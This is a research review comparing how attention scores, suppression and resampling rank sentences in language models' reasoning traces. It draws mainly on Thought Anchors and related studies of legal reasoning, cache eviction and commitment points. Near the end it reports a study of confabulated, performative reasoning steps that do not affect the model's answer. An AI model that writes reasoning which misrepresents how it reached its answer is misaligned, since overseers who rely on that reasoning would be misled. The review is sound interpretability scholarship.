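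| Rollouts | Ending in 19 | Ending in 20 | KL divergence from the kept set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal kept | 80% | 20% | 0 |
| All replacements | 60% | 40% | 0.10 |
| Replacements with a different meaning | 40% | 60% | 0.38 |

The unfiltered score is about a quarter of the filtered one, because the repeats dilute the effect. It therefore underestimates sentences that the model tends to repeat, at least when replacements with the same meaning lead to the same answers. Bogdan and colleagues write instead that it may overestimate them.

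The threshold of 0.8 was the median similarity between originals and replacements, so the filter removes about half of all rollouts. Calculations tend to have fewer usable rollouts because their replacements, like those for restatements of the problem, are more often near-copies than the replacements for plans or expressions of doubt, which often mean something different. Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores become noisy when fewer than about ten rollouts remain. For an answer that the model gives half the time, the standard error of its estimated share is 5 percentage points with 100 rollouts, 7 with 50 and 16 with ten. Suppression and deletion involve no sampling, so they don't have this error.

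Because the samples are small, an answer can appear after a replacement but in none of the 100 rollouts that keep the original sentence, which makes the KL divergence infinite. An implementation has to prevent this, for instance by adding a small amount to every answer's count.

#### What resampling measures

Resampling keeps only the text before the sentence fixed. The sentence and everything after it can vary, including the number of steps and the method the model uses. The score therefore measures the sentence's total effect on the final answer.

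This score doesn't depend on the rest of the original trace, because the model writes a new continuation even in the rollouts that keep the sentence. Resampling therefore measures how much the sentence tends to matter from that point on, while suppression and deletion measure its role in the original text that followed. A sentence could be vital to the recorded solution yet have low counterfactual importance because the model usually reaches the same answer another way.

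The effect is easier to see when accuracy is plotted instead of KL divergence. In the base-16 trace, the share of rollouts that reach the right answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, as the model commits to 20 bits, then rises sharply at sentence 13, which has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. Across the traces, plans and expressions of doubt scored higher than calculations and recalled facts, whereas the forced-answer method had ranked calculations highest.

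Resampling reveals little about sentences that come after the model has settled on an answer, because replacing them hardly ever changes the outcome and every score would be close to zero. Bogdan and colleagues therefore analyse only the part of each trace before the point where more than 98% of rollouts give the same answer.

Even when the replacement sentence has a different meaning, the model may come up with the original idea again a few sentences later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a stricter score that counts only rollouts in which the idea never returns.

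#### Effects on particular later sentences

The same rollouts can show how one sentence affects another. The question is how much more often a given later sentence, or one with a similar meaning, appears when the earlier sentence is present. Bogdan and colleagues define the sentence-to-sentence effect as a difference between two probabilities:

$$\text{importance}(S_i \to S_j) = P(S_j \text{ appears} \mid S_i \text{ kept}) - P(S_j \text{ appears} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)$$

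To estimate each probability, they find the sentence in each rollout whose embedding is closest to that of $S_j$. If the similarity is at least 0.8, the rollout counts as containing $S_j$. The match can come anywhere in the rollout, since a new continuation may reach the same idea at a different sentence number.

One problem in the study is to find how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. In an incorrect solution, sentence 12 is a plan to count the 4s in the units place, and it raises the probability of sentence 16, "Starting with the 4's," by 39 percentage points. Sentence 64 is a remark that the difference between the two totals seems large, and it raises the probability of sentence 65, a proposal to go through each step again, by 32 points.

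Effects can also be negative. Sentence 39 adds up the 4s and gets 187. It lowers the probability of sentence 83, another check of the 4s in the hundreds place, by 22 points. Suppression can't distinguish negative effects from positive ones, because the KL divergence measures only the size of a change.

To give each sentence a single score, the researchers take the absolute values of its effects on sentences at least five positions later, so that positive and negative effects don't cancel out, and average them. This score measures how much a sentence alters the rest of the reasoning, while counterfactual importance measures only its effect on the final answer. A sentence can score highly on one and not the other. For example, a proposal to check the arithmetic might lead to ten new sentences that confirm the answer the model would have given anyway.

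The sentence-to-sentence effect is also a total effect, so the 39 points include any influence of sentence 12 on sentence 16 that passes through the three sentences between them.

### What each method costs

The estimates below are simple arithmetic for an average trace of 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, not running costs that Bogdan and colleagues measured.

| Method | Extra work | Extra tokens |
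|---|---|---|
| Attention score | none | 0 |
| Suppression | 144 passes over the trace | 0.6 million read |
| Deletion | 144 passes over a slightly shorter trace | 0.6 million read |
| Resampling | 14,400 rollouts | 30 million written |

The attention score needs no extra computation if the software saved the attention weights. Suppression takes 144 passes of 4,208 tokens each, or 605,952 tokens in total. Deletion shortens each pass by about 29 tokens, which makes almost no difference. Hiding or deleting a sentence doesn't affect the text before it, so an implementation could reuse the computation for that text and roughly halve both totals.

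The resampling figure assumes that each rollout is as long as the part of the original trace it replaces, so the average rollout is about half the trace, or 2,104 tokens. The true figure could be higher or lower. For example, a model that follows a wrong approach may write far more than the original trace contained.

The method can use each set of 100 rollouts for two sentences. Rollouts from the end of sentence 13 keep sentence 13 and replace sentence 14, so they serve as the "with" set for sentence 13 and the "without" set for sentence 14. Without this reuse, each sentence would need 200 rollouts, and the total would be about 60 million tokens. Measuring sentence-to-sentence effects needs no further rollouts, but requires embedding every sentence in the existing ones. At an average of 72 sentences per rollout, that is about a million sentences, which a small embedding model can handle.

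For each sentence, resampling processes half the trace 100 times, while suppression processes all of it once. Resampling therefore processes 50 times as many tokens, whatever the trace's length. The difference in running time is probably larger, because a model can process existing text in parallel but has to write new text one token at a time. Running many rollouts at once makes better use of the hardware, but each rollout still has to generate its tokens in order.

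The number of tokens resampling takes is proportional to the number of rollouts. With ten rollouts per sentence, it takes about 3 million tokens, only five times as many as suppression. But the filter would then leave about five usable replacements for a typical sentence, too few to distinguish a moderate effect from chance.

The compute needed for all three interventions grows faster than the length of the trace, because a longer trace has more sentences to test and more text to process for each. A trace twice as long, with 288 sentences and 8,416 tokens, would take about 2.4 million tokens for suppression or deletion and 121 million for resampling.

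## How closely the rankings match

Attention scores would save nearly all of this computation if they ranked sentences in the same order as the interventions do. Bogdan and colleagues compared the rankings on their 20 traces and found only weak agreement. The average Spearman correlation was 0.22 between attention and resampling, and 0.19 between attention and suppression.

### The *Thought Anchors* comparison

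Bogdan and colleagues ran R1-Distill-Qwen-14B ten times on each of 1,000 questions from MATH, a collection of competition-style problems. They picked ten that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, because replacing one sentence would rarely change the answer if the model almost always succeeded or almost always failed. They also dropped the last part of each trace, after the answer had settled, which left 74 sentences in the base-16 trace.

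The researchers compared each sentence's receiver-head score, based on 64 heads, with its average effect on later sentences under suppression and under resampling. They correlated the scores within each trace and then averaged the 20 correlations.

| Comparison | Items ranked | Mean Spearman correlation | 95% interval | Traces with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and resampling | sentences | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 | 18 of 20 |
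| Attention and suppression | sentences | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 | not reported |
| Suppression and resampling | pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 | 19 of 20 |
| Suppression and resampling, fewer than five sentences apart | pairs of sentences | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 | not reported |

Bogdan and colleagues compared suppression with resampling by ranking the effects of each sentence on each later sentence, instead of giving each sentence one overall score. The two rankings correlated more strongly for sentences fewer than five apart. They attribute this to resampling effects being more often direct over short distances, like the effects that suppression measures. Distance itself could also raise the correlation, if both kinds of effect are strongest on the next sentence and then fade.

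The link between attention and resampling is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two were unrelated, 18 or more positive correlations out of 20 would occur about twice in 10,000 attempts. That calculation slightly overstates the evidence because it treats the traces as independent, when each problem supplied two of them. The link could still be indirect, for example if both scores depend on a sentence's position in the trace.

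The correlation also varied between traces. The width of the interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.14 across traces, so the correlation in a single trace could plausibly be anywhere from about -0.05 to 0.5. Much of this spread may be chance, since chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.10 even if each trace had 100 independent sentences. Someone debugging one trace can't assume that attention is informative there.

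All four figures come from one model solving ten mathematics problems. Bogdan and colleagues repeated the resampling and the search for receiver heads on R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They didn't repeat the suppression experiment on that model, and they report no correlations for it.

### What a correlation of 0.22 means

The figures in this part restate the published correlation in more intuitive terms. They are calculated by assuming that the two scores have a joint normal distribution, and Bogdan and colleagues do not report them.

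Under this assumption, a Spearman correlation $\rho$ corresponds to a Pearson correlation $r$, which uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks. The Pearson correlation then gives the share of sentence pairs that the two scores put in the same order:

$$r = 2\sin\left(\frac{\pi\rho}{6}\right), \qquad P(\text{same order}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

For $\rho = 0.22$, $r$ is 0.23 and the share is 57%, compared with 50% for unrelated scores. The overlap between the top tenths also follows from $r$. A sentence is in the top tenth if its score is at least 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. A sentence that passes this threshold on one score has an 18% chance of passing it on the other, compared with 10% if the scores are unrelated.

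| Spearman correlation | Share of one top tenth that is also in the other | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.22 | 18% | 57% |
| 0.50 | 34% | 67% |
| 0.72 | 50% | 76% |
| 0.90 | 70% | 86% |

With a correlation of 0.22, the top ten sentences by attention in a trace with 100 scored sentences would include about two of the top ten by resampling, compared with one on average for a random choice of ten. For the two lists to share half their sentences, the correlation would have to be about 0.72. Across the confidence interval around 0.22, the overlap ranges only from 16% to 22%.

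Under the same assumption, a Spearman correlation of 0.22 corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.15. In 2019, Jain and Wallace found an average tau twice as high between attention scores and the effects of deleting words in film reviews, but 0.15 is within the range they found across their datasets.

The top-ten figure depends heavily on the assumption of joint normality, which spreads the agreement evenly through the ranking. The agreement could instead be concentrated at the top. Suppose attention and resampling shared 83% of their top tenth, but the order within the top tenth and the order of all the other sentences were random. The Spearman correlation would be only 0.22, because the other 90% of sentences would contribute almost nothing to it. Attention would then be an excellent way to find the most influential sentences, despite the low correlation. The two scores could also agree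 on the middle and bottom of the ranking but share very few of their top sentences.

The overlap between the two methods' top-k sentences would show which of these is closer to the truth, but Bogdan and colleagues don't report it. They come closest when they discuss the base-16 trace, where suppression picked out links between sentences such as 12, 32, 43, 59 and 66. They write that many of these sentences also received high attention from receiver heads, but they don't give a count. They chose this single trace as an illustration, so it provides little evidence about how often the top sentences match.

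### Effects on the final answer

The correlations in *Thought Anchors* all concern effects on later sentences. A sentence can change much of the text that follows without affecting the answer, so the correlation of 0.22 may not hold for effects on the answer. A researcher who wants to know what led a model to its answer needs the correlation between attention and counterfactual importance, which Bogdan and colleagues don't report.

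The reported average scores for different types of sentence allow an indirect comparison. Plans and expressions of doubt score high on both attention and counterfactual importance, while calculations score low on both. Sentences that check earlier work are among the most attended types, but their counterfactual importance is fairly low. They tend to come in the second half of the trace, and a check that confirms the existing answer doesn't change it.

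Two scores can have similar averages for each type of sentence but differ on most individual sentences. For example, plans might score slightly higher than calculations on both measures, even though the plans that receive the most attention are not the ones that change the answer. The similarity in averages could even account for the whole correlation of 0.22. If so, a researcher could do just as well by picking out the plans and expressions of doubt, without measuring attention. Correlating the scores among sentences of the same type could test this, but Bogdan and colleagues don't report doing so.

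### A replication on legal reasoning

JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz did compare attention with effects on the final answer. In 2026, they adapted the *Thought Anchors* methods to legal reasoning in a five-day project for ARENA, a training programme in AI safety research. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote 92 fictional criminal cases, and other models reasoned about each one and returned a verdict of guilty or innocent. In one case, police find 47 grams of cocaine in a man's flat. The law presumes that anyone with more than 28 grams intends to sell it, but the man says he bought in bulk for his own use to get a discount from his supplier.

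The researchers focused on 18 ambiguous cases, in which between three and seven of ten traces ended in "innocent". They measured a sentence's importance by whether resampling it changed the verdict. They also averaged the attention each sentence received over the whole trace, without selecting receiver heads.

The Pearson correlation between the attention and causal scores was 0.23. Attention went mostly to recent sentences, whatever their importance, and most of the sentences that strongly affected the verdict received less attention than average. Attention from the sentence that states the verdict was not clearly higher for the important sentences, apart from a few examples that the researchers describe as cherry-picked.

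The legal study's 0.23 is close to the 0.22 in *Thought Anchors*, but this could easily be a coincidence because the two studies measured different things. The legal study used ordinary attention and effects on the verdict, whereas *Thought Anchors* used selected heads, excluded nearby sentences and measured effects on later text. A Pearson correlation is also more sensitive to extreme scores than a Spearman correlation.

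The sample was also small. The main resampling experiment used Llama 70B, but the attention results that the researchers illustrate come from Qwen 1.5B, for which they had only five cases and ten rollouts. With ten rollouts, the estimated share of guilty verdicts can easily be off by 16 percentage points. JeaniceK and colleagues give no confidence interval for the correlation, but if it were based on 100 independent sentences, the 95% interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.41. They acknowledge that they may have had too little data to tell whether attention and importance diverge.

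They also found very little overlap between the sentences that scored highest on different methods, but they judged this by eye and calculated no correlations. They ran resampling on Llama 70B and Qwen 1.5B, but ran deletion and the search for receiver heads on R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Sentence rankings from different models can be compared only if the models process the same trace. The low overlap is therefore weak evidence that the methods disagree.

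Thought Anchors reported correlations of mostly about 0.2, which JeaniceK and colleagues call "high" when they contrast them with their own result. Two rankings with a correlation that low would often seem to have little in common, so the studies disagree less than this contrast suggests.

The studies differ more clearly in which types of sentence mattered. In the legal cases, the most important sentences usually recalled facts, whereas in mathematics they were usually plans or expressions of doubt. JeaniceK and colleagues suspect that this reflects the task, because a verdict depends on weighing many facts. They found receiver heads in the later layers of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but don't report which types of sentence those heads attended to. If the heads attend most to plans in legal reasoning, as they do in mathematics, their scores would match the causal scores less well in the legal cases.

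### Attention and activation patching

In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) combined attention with another kind of intervention, activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on two similar texts that lead to different answers, then copies the model's internal vector for one token from the first run into the second. If the second answer moves towards the first, the copied vector contained information that the answer depends on.

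The first analysis measured how much the final written solution attended to the reasoning, using 100 traces for each of three distilled DeepSeek models. The heads that attended most to the reasoning were mainly in the middle layers, such as layers 8 to 16 in R1-Llama-8B. As the model wrote its solution, these heads' attention tended to move forward through the trace in step with the writing.

The researchers used such a head to trace one error. A 1.5-billion-parameter model was simplifying an expression when it wrote "C is 0" without justification and left out the constant term, -24. Attention averaged over all heads was mostly on nearby words. The selected head attended about five times as strongly as the average to an earlier remark that a different term, $0r^3$, was zero and could be ignored. The model probably confused the two terms, but the researchers didn't confirm this by removing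 or changing the remark to see whether the error disappeared.

The patching experiment used pairs of simple questions generated by OpenAI's o1 model, such as "Does a pentagon have 5 or 6 sides?" and the same question about a hexagon. A standard phrase stating the answer was added to each reasoning trace so that the tokens in the two versions lined up. The effect was scored from 0, for no change in the model's preference between the answers, to 1, for a complete switch. Patching the token that differed between the two versions moved the preference by up to about 0.5.

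Zhang and colleagues call this highly effective in flipping the answer. But if the model's original preferences were equally strong in the two runs, a score of 0.5 would leave it favoring neither answer. That is still a large effect for a single token, and good evidence that the model uses what it has written.

Patching the token in the reasoning had less effect in later layers, while patching the tokens just before the answer had more. This suggests that information moves from the reasoning to the answer around the layers where the effect shifts, which are roughly the layers with the heads that attend most to the reasoning. The overlap supports the idea that attention carries the information, but it compares layers rather than individual sentences. The researchers patched only a few tokens in a phrase they had inserted and did not rank the steps of a natural trace by their causal effect,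 so the study can't show whether the steps that get the most attention matter most.

### Evidence from cache eviction

Methods that save memory by discarding some tokens' stored keys and values provide another indirect test. If attention scores identify the important tokens, keeping the tokens with the highest scores should preserve the model's accuracy better than choosing tokens by other rules.

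*EpiKV* (2026) tests this on reasoning traces with a method that scores tokens using the model's internal vectors, without attention, to choose which ones to keep in memory. Multiplying each token's score by the total attention it had received lowered accuracy on 100 mathematics problems from 73% to 71% when the memory limit was 1,024 tokens and raised it by four points when the limit was 2,048. Neither difference was statistically significant, so attention added no measurable benefit, although 100 problems are too few to rule out a benefit of several points.

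Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Small Frequency Corrections Can Change What Survives KV Cache Compression*, introduced TwinKV, a method that ranks stored tokens by the strength of their value vectors and marks down those whose keys resemble many others in the text. It uses attention only to decide how many tokens each head keeps. With half the cache removed, TwinKV had a higher average score than five other methods, including a version of H2O, which ranks tokens by accumulated attention. The tests covered four models and three sets of long-text tasks. This is evidence that attention is not the best way to choose which tokens to keep, but the researchers compared accuracy and did not correlate attention with causal importance. They also switched off the Qwen model's reasoning mode, so the result may not apply to reasoning traces.

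Accuracy after eviction is also an imprecise measure of importance, because models store much of their reasoning more than once. *Random Attention* (2026) points out that a reasoning trace often repeats itself, and that each key-value head keeps its own copy of every token, so a token is lost completely only if every head discards it. In one experiment with Qwen3-4B, the researchers planted a fact in the text and controlled which heads kept it. Three of the eight heads could each preserve usable information about the fact on their own. A method that ranks tokens poorly may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, as long as a copy of what it discards survives somewhere.

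### Converging methods or weak agreement

In slides for a March 2026 talk, Macar and colleagues list as a main conclusion that black-box and white-box methods "converge on same sentences". The black-box method, resampling, uses only the model's text, while the white-box methods use attention or suppression inside the model. *Thought Anchors* is more cautious about the receiver-head scores, describing their correlation with resampling as nominally weak to moderate but consistent.

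Attention's correlations with the two causal interventions, 0.22 and 0.19, are about as high as the correlation of 0.20 between the interventions themselves, suppression and resampling. Bogdan and colleagues call 0.20 substantial because the two methods measure partly different kinds of influence and resampling is noisy. Attention does well by that standard. Since the causal tests correlate only weakly with each other, a low correlation with either one doesn't show that attention is a bad measure.

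But this comparison may overstate how well attention does, because the correlation of 0.20 between suppression and resampling is for pairs of sentences. Averaging a sentence's effect over dozens of later sentences removes some of the noise in the estimates for single pairs, so ranking whole sentences by the two methods could give a correlation well above 0.20. Bogdan and colleagues have the data to calculate that correlation but don't report it. Without it, we can't tell whether attention matches the interventions about as well as they match each other.

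The researchers also tested whether receiver heads matter to the model's reasoning by disabling them while it worked on 32 problems. Its normal accuracy was 64%. Disabling 512 receiver heads, more than a quarter of all the heads in the model, reduced accuracy to 28%. Disabling the same number of other heads in the same layers reduced it to 37%, a significantly smaller drop. But disabling 128 heads had no significant effect for either group, and the attention score in the correlations was based on only 64 receiver heads. The experiment suggests that receiver heads as a group contribute somewhat more to accuracy than other heads, but it doesn't test whether the sentences they attend to are the important ones.

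The evidence so far suggests that attention scores and causal tests agree only weakly. Both pick out some of the same types of sentence, particularly plans and expressions of doubt. The published correlations are not enough to show that they pick out the same individual sentences, and the overlap figures that could support that claim are missing.

Bogdan and colleagues suggest that receiver-head scores could still be useful because they take little computation to produce, and even a weak correlation can save work. Suppose a researcher has a trace of 100 sentences and wants to find the ten with the largest resampling effects. If receiver-head scores and resampling effects are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.22, resampling only the 34 sentences with the highest receiver-head scores would find about five of the ten, for roughly a third of the usual computation. Choosing 34 sentences at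 random would find three or four.

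## Disagreement because the scores measure different effects

Two accurate scores can rank the same sentences differently if they measure different things. A short invented example shows how much attention, suppression and resampling scores can differ even when each method works perfectly.

### A toy trace

A model has to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 40. It writes a plan, a computation, a restatement of the result and an answer:

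1. "I'll pair the numbers from the two ends."
2. "That makes 20 pairs of 41, and 20 × 41 = 820."
3. "So the total is 820."
4. "The answer is 820."

| Sentence | Attention from the answer | Effect of suppression on the answer (nats) | Effect of resampling on the answer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.05 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Computation | 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.08 |
| Restatement | 0.60 | 0.013 | 0 |

The model needs only the number 820 to write the answer. Most of its attention goes to the restatement because that is the nearest and simplest place to find the number.

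Suppressing the computation lowers the probability that the model writes "820" as its answer only from 99% to 98%, a KL divergence of 0.004 nats, because the restatement still contains 820. Suppressing the restatement lowers the probability only to 97%, because the computation is still there. The computation would have a large direct effect on the restatement, but the scores that average over later sentences leave out pairs of sentences this close together.

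Resampling gives the opposite ranking. With the plan in place, 90 of 100 rollouts end in 820. When the model writes something else instead, it often adds the numbers one at a time and makes a slip, so only 50 rollouts do. Counting all wrong answers as one, the plan's importance is:

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} = 0.51 \text{ nats}$$

Once the model has the plan, it does the same multiplication in most rollouts. Including the correct multiplication raises the share of right answers from 90% to 98%, a change of 0.08 nats, while including the restatement has no effect.

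The rank correlation between attention and resampling is -1 here, but neither score is wrong. Attention ranks the restatement higher because the model drew on it when writing the answer, while the plan scores higher under resampling, which measures how much a step changed the course of the reasoning.

Real traces show similar effects. In *Counting on Thinking*, reasoning made the letters of a string influence the answer almost equally, although the answer's attention to the letters stayed concentrated on the two ends. The model had written down counts as it went, and the answer attended to those counts. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that when a single important step was deleted, the model could still recover the correct answer from the remaining steps.

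The difference between direct and total effects probably explains only part of the mismatch. If it explained all of it, attention should match suppression better than it matches resampling, as it does in the toy trace. In the 20 traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied, attention's correlation was 0.19 with suppression and 0.22 with resampling. The toy trace is only a rough guide to these results, because their attention score covers all distant later sentences and not just the answer.

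### The base-16 trace

The researchers published the text of the trace about the number of bits in 66666 and named the sentences that each method picked out, which allows a check on real sentences. For suppression, the table separates sources (the sentences the researchers hid) from targets (the later sentences whose predicted words changed).

| Method | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Resampling | 13 |
| Receiver heads | 20, 34, 42, 46, 59, 64 |
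| Suppression, sources | 12, 32, 43 |
| Suppression, targets | 43, 46, 59, 65, 66 |

Sentence 13 proposes the decimal conversion. The sentences that receiver heads attend to include 20, which starts the arithmetic; 34, which gives a formula for the number of bits; 42 and 64, which repeat the earlier answer of 20 bits; 46, which starts a check; and 59, which is "That seems correct." The suppression links run from sentence 12 to 43 and 66, from 43 to 65, and from 32 to 46 and 59. The link from 43 to 65 connects the answer of 19 bits to the question of why the two answers differ.

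Bogdan and colleagues present the case as evidence that the methods agree, and write that many sentences found by suppression also receive high attention from receiver heads. The published lists give this claim limited support. Sentence 13 is on neither of the other methods' lists. Of the seven sentences in the suppression links, only 46 and 59 are also on the receiver-head list, and both are targets in those links.

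A high attention score means that later text attends strongly to a sentence, so the comparable suppression measure is the sentence's effect on later text as a source. None of the three sources is among the six receiver-head sentences. Counting neighbouring sentences as matches gives one match, because sentence 43 is next to sentence 42. But the six sentences and their neighbours make up 18 of the 74 sentences analysed, so three sentences chosen at random would produce 0.7 matches on average.

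The targets match the receiver-head list better. Four of the five are on it or next to a sentence that is, compared with about 1.2 expected by chance. Sentences that draw on distant earlier text may therefore also be the ones that later text attends to. Sentence 46, for example, refers back to a finished calculation and starts a check that the next dozen sentences carry out. This pattern would help describe how traces are organised, but it wouldn't show that two measures of a sentence's influence agree.

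The lists are too selective to settle the matter. Bogdan and Macar give the six receiver-head sentences as examples, and the suppression links are peaks that the researchers picked from a table of sentence pairs. A sentence could have a large average effect without producing any of those peaks. Comparing the scores for all 74 sentences would be a much better test.

Sentence 13 is missing from the other lists, as we would expect from the toy trace. Sentences 14 to 41 carry out the conversion, so the model can still see its work when sentence 13 is hidden. Later text depends more on the value 419,430 and the formula than on the proposal in sentence 13. That proposal also wasn't entirely new, since sentence 12 had raised the idea of "actually converting the number".

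When the model had to write a new sentence 13, however, it could take a different approach. Of the five replacements the researchers list, two led to the right answer, including the near-copy that proposed converting to decimal first. The three that led to a wrong answer included a plan to convert the first few digits to binary and a vague "Let me think about the conversion process."

Bogdan and Macar overstate their case when they write that sentence 13 determines the contents of all the later sentences. They kept 74 sentences for analysis because rollouts had not yet settled on one answer, so the outcome was still open long after sentence 13. They also call their methods complementary, which fits the lists better than convergence does. Resampling finds where the model turns towards the right method, while suppression and receiver heads show how the model used and checked the results.

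### Types of sentence

The methods agree more on types of sentences than on individual sentences. Bogdan and colleagues had GPT-4o label each sentence by its function, then averaged the scores for each type.

| Type | Example from the base-16 trace | Attention from receiver heads | Counterfactual importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 13: convert to decimal | high | high |
| Expression of doubt | 42: earlier I got 20 bits | high | high |
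| Check | 46: go over the calculations again | high | fairly low |
| Recalled fact | 34: formula for the number of bits | low | low |
| Calculation | 32: the sum that gives 419,430 | low | low |

In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, plans and expressions of doubt again scored higher than recalled facts and calculations on both measures.

These are averages, and the base-16 trace contains exceptions. Sentence 34 is a recalled fact that receiver heads attend to strongly, and sentence 32 is a calculation that is the source of two of the five suppression links. In the trace about page numbers, the calculation in sentence 63 that there are 89 more 4s than 8s raises the probability of six later doubts and checks by 16 to 28 percentage points each. So although the average calculation has little effect on later sentences, a single one can affect many of them.

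#### Why checks divide the methods

A check can affect later text without changing the answer, because the model moves on once it has written that the result seems correct. In the page-number trace, sentence 83 rechecks the 4s in the hundreds place. It raises the probability of sentence 86, which confirms the count, by 43 points, but the solution's final answer was wrong.

Other checks do find errors. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) studies cases where a model checks a step and explicitly corrects it. After correction, the share of correct steps rises from 64% to 84%, and the corrected versions are more likely than the originals to contribute to a correct final answer (20% against 5%). These figures come from observing traces, not from removing the checks, but they suggest that at least some checks improve the reasoning.

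Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used resampling to measure how individual steps affect the answer. They tested small Qwen3 models on mathematics problems and generated 50 rollouts from each point. Their score, the advantage, is the change in the probability that the model reaches its original answer. They call a step consequential if it changes this probability by more than 10 percentage points.

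Their results partly contradict *Thought Anchors*. In correct solutions by the 1.7-billion-parameter model with its reasoning mode on, calculations and expressions of doubt were most often consequential. With it off, the top types were checks and expressions of doubt, but the model wrote few of either, so those estimates are less certain. Plans did not rank highest in either mode.

Several differences between the studies could explain this. Du and colleagues split the text at blank lines, so one of their steps can contain both a plan and the calculation that follows. They also counted how many steps passed a threshold, whereas Bogdan and colleagues averaged the scores. The models and problems differed too. In the reasoning model, calculations ranked first on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, while expressions of doubt ranked first on two sets of competition problems. The ranking of types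 is therefore less settled than it appears from the *Thought Anchors* results alone.

A sentence's type is also an unreliable guide to its importance. In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. Both steps look like ordinary doubts, but the first left the probability of the final answer unchanged, while the second uncovered a sign error and raised that probability from about 52% to 94%. Under 2% of steps were consequential in the main dataset, and even fewer with the reasoning mode on, so two types can have similar average effects even when a few sentences produce nearly all of the effect.

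### Predetermined steps

Calculations score low on counterfactual importance but highest under the forced-answer method, in which researchers make the model answer immediately. Suppose that in the toy trace, 10% of forced answers are 820 both before and after the model writes the plan, and 97% are 820 after the computation. The forced-answer method then gives the plan no importance and the computation nearly all of it.

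In the base-16 trace, forcing the model to answer at sentence 13 gave zero accuracy, although that sentence sharply raised the accuracy of complete rollouts.

Once a model has written a plan, it is often almost certain to carry out the calculations that follow. The replacement sentences that Bogdan and colleagues sampled are consistent with this. The model usually replaced a calculation with another calculation, often with much the same content, but it often replaced a plan with a different type of sentence.

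A formula from Du and colleagues shows how strongly this lowers the score of a predetermined step. Let *Q* be the probability of reaching the original answer with the step in place, and *V* the probability when the model continues from just before it. The advantage is *Q* − *V*. But some of the rollouts behind *V* contain the same step again. If the model writes it with probability $\pi$, the difference between writing this step and writing any other is:

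$$A_{\text{other}} = \frac{Q - V}{1 - \pi}$$

Suppose the model reaches the answer 90% of the time with the step and 50% of the time with any other step, a difference of 40 points. If it writes the step half the time, *V* is 70% and the advantage is 20 points. If it writes the step 99% of the time, *V* is 89.6% and the advantage is 0.4 points.

Counterfactual importance filters out rollouts in which the model repeats the step, but if the model writes that step 99% of the time, only about one rollout in 100 would be left. Du and colleagues did not test their corrected measure, because it is hard to decide when two steps count as the same.

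A step can therefore be necessary to an argument and still have no measurable effect under resampling. Du and colleagues give the example of a model evaluating a logical expression. The model has to work out each part, but a strong model reliably gets every part right, so no single step changes its chances of reaching the correct answer. They argue that such a step should score zero because it adds nothing the model wasn't already going to do. That is reasonable when looking for turning points, but someone auditing the logic would still want to read the step.

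Changing a calculation's result without letting the model redo the calculation shows that the result matters. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) describes replacing intermediate values in a model's working on two tasks. The later steps and the final answer often changed to match the new value, which shows that the model was using the written number. Resampling would give such a number a low score only because the model would normally write the same one again.

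Even two tests that change numbers can disagree about a step. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) cut the trace off after a step, force an answer, and compare the original step with a copy whose numbers are slightly altered. They do this with the earlier text intact to test whether the step is necessary, and again with the earlier numbers altered too to test whether the step is sufficient to lead the model to its original answer.

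In the toy trace, changing the restatement to 823 might make no difference if the computation still gives 820, so the restatement would score low on necessity. But if the computation gave a wrong number, a correct restatement could be enough to produce 820, so it would score high on sufficiency. Zhao and colleagues found many mismatches between the two scores and averaged them into one. The average helps find steps that matter in neither way, but it doesn't show which kind of importance a step has.

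That combined score runs from 0 to 1. The average step in a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to competition problems scored about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. In other models, calculations made up most of the lowest-scoring steps. Since calculations are also very common, this doesn't show that an individual calculation is less likely to matter than another type of step.

### Steps after the answer is settled

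Models often keep writing after they have settled on an answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) located the point where a model settles by cutting traces off after each sentence, forcing an answer and recording the model's confidence in it. They tested three open models on mathematics, logic and science questions, and kept only traces in which the reasoning clearly raised confidence in the final answer.

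Confidence usually rose in one jump. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The researchers call the sentence that produces this jump the commitment boundary. Depending on the dataset, the boundary came after 43% to 68% of the reasoning in gpt-oss-20b, and after only 13% to 23% in Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. After the boundary, the models still hedged and rechecked their work, but their confidence stayed high.

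Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers on either side of the boundary in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems. They removed everything after the boundary when altering numbers before it, but left the earlier text intact when altering numbers after it.

| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, alterations before the boundary | Answer unchanged, alterations after the boundary |
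|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

They conclude that the later text has little or no effect on the answer. The design of the comparison makes that conclusion more likely, because in the second test the model still had a clean copy of the reasoning that had led it to the answer. Even so, altering half the later numbers changed 28% of the answers. The model was evidently still using the later text, and errors there could lead it to a wrong answer. The original text agreed with the answer the model already had.

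*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 1,704 steps, from 314 traces, that its method flagged as confabulated. The model never changed its answer during these steps, and 90.1% of them moved the answer's probability by less than 0.001. The analysis covers only flagged steps, so it can't show how often checks in general overturn an answer.

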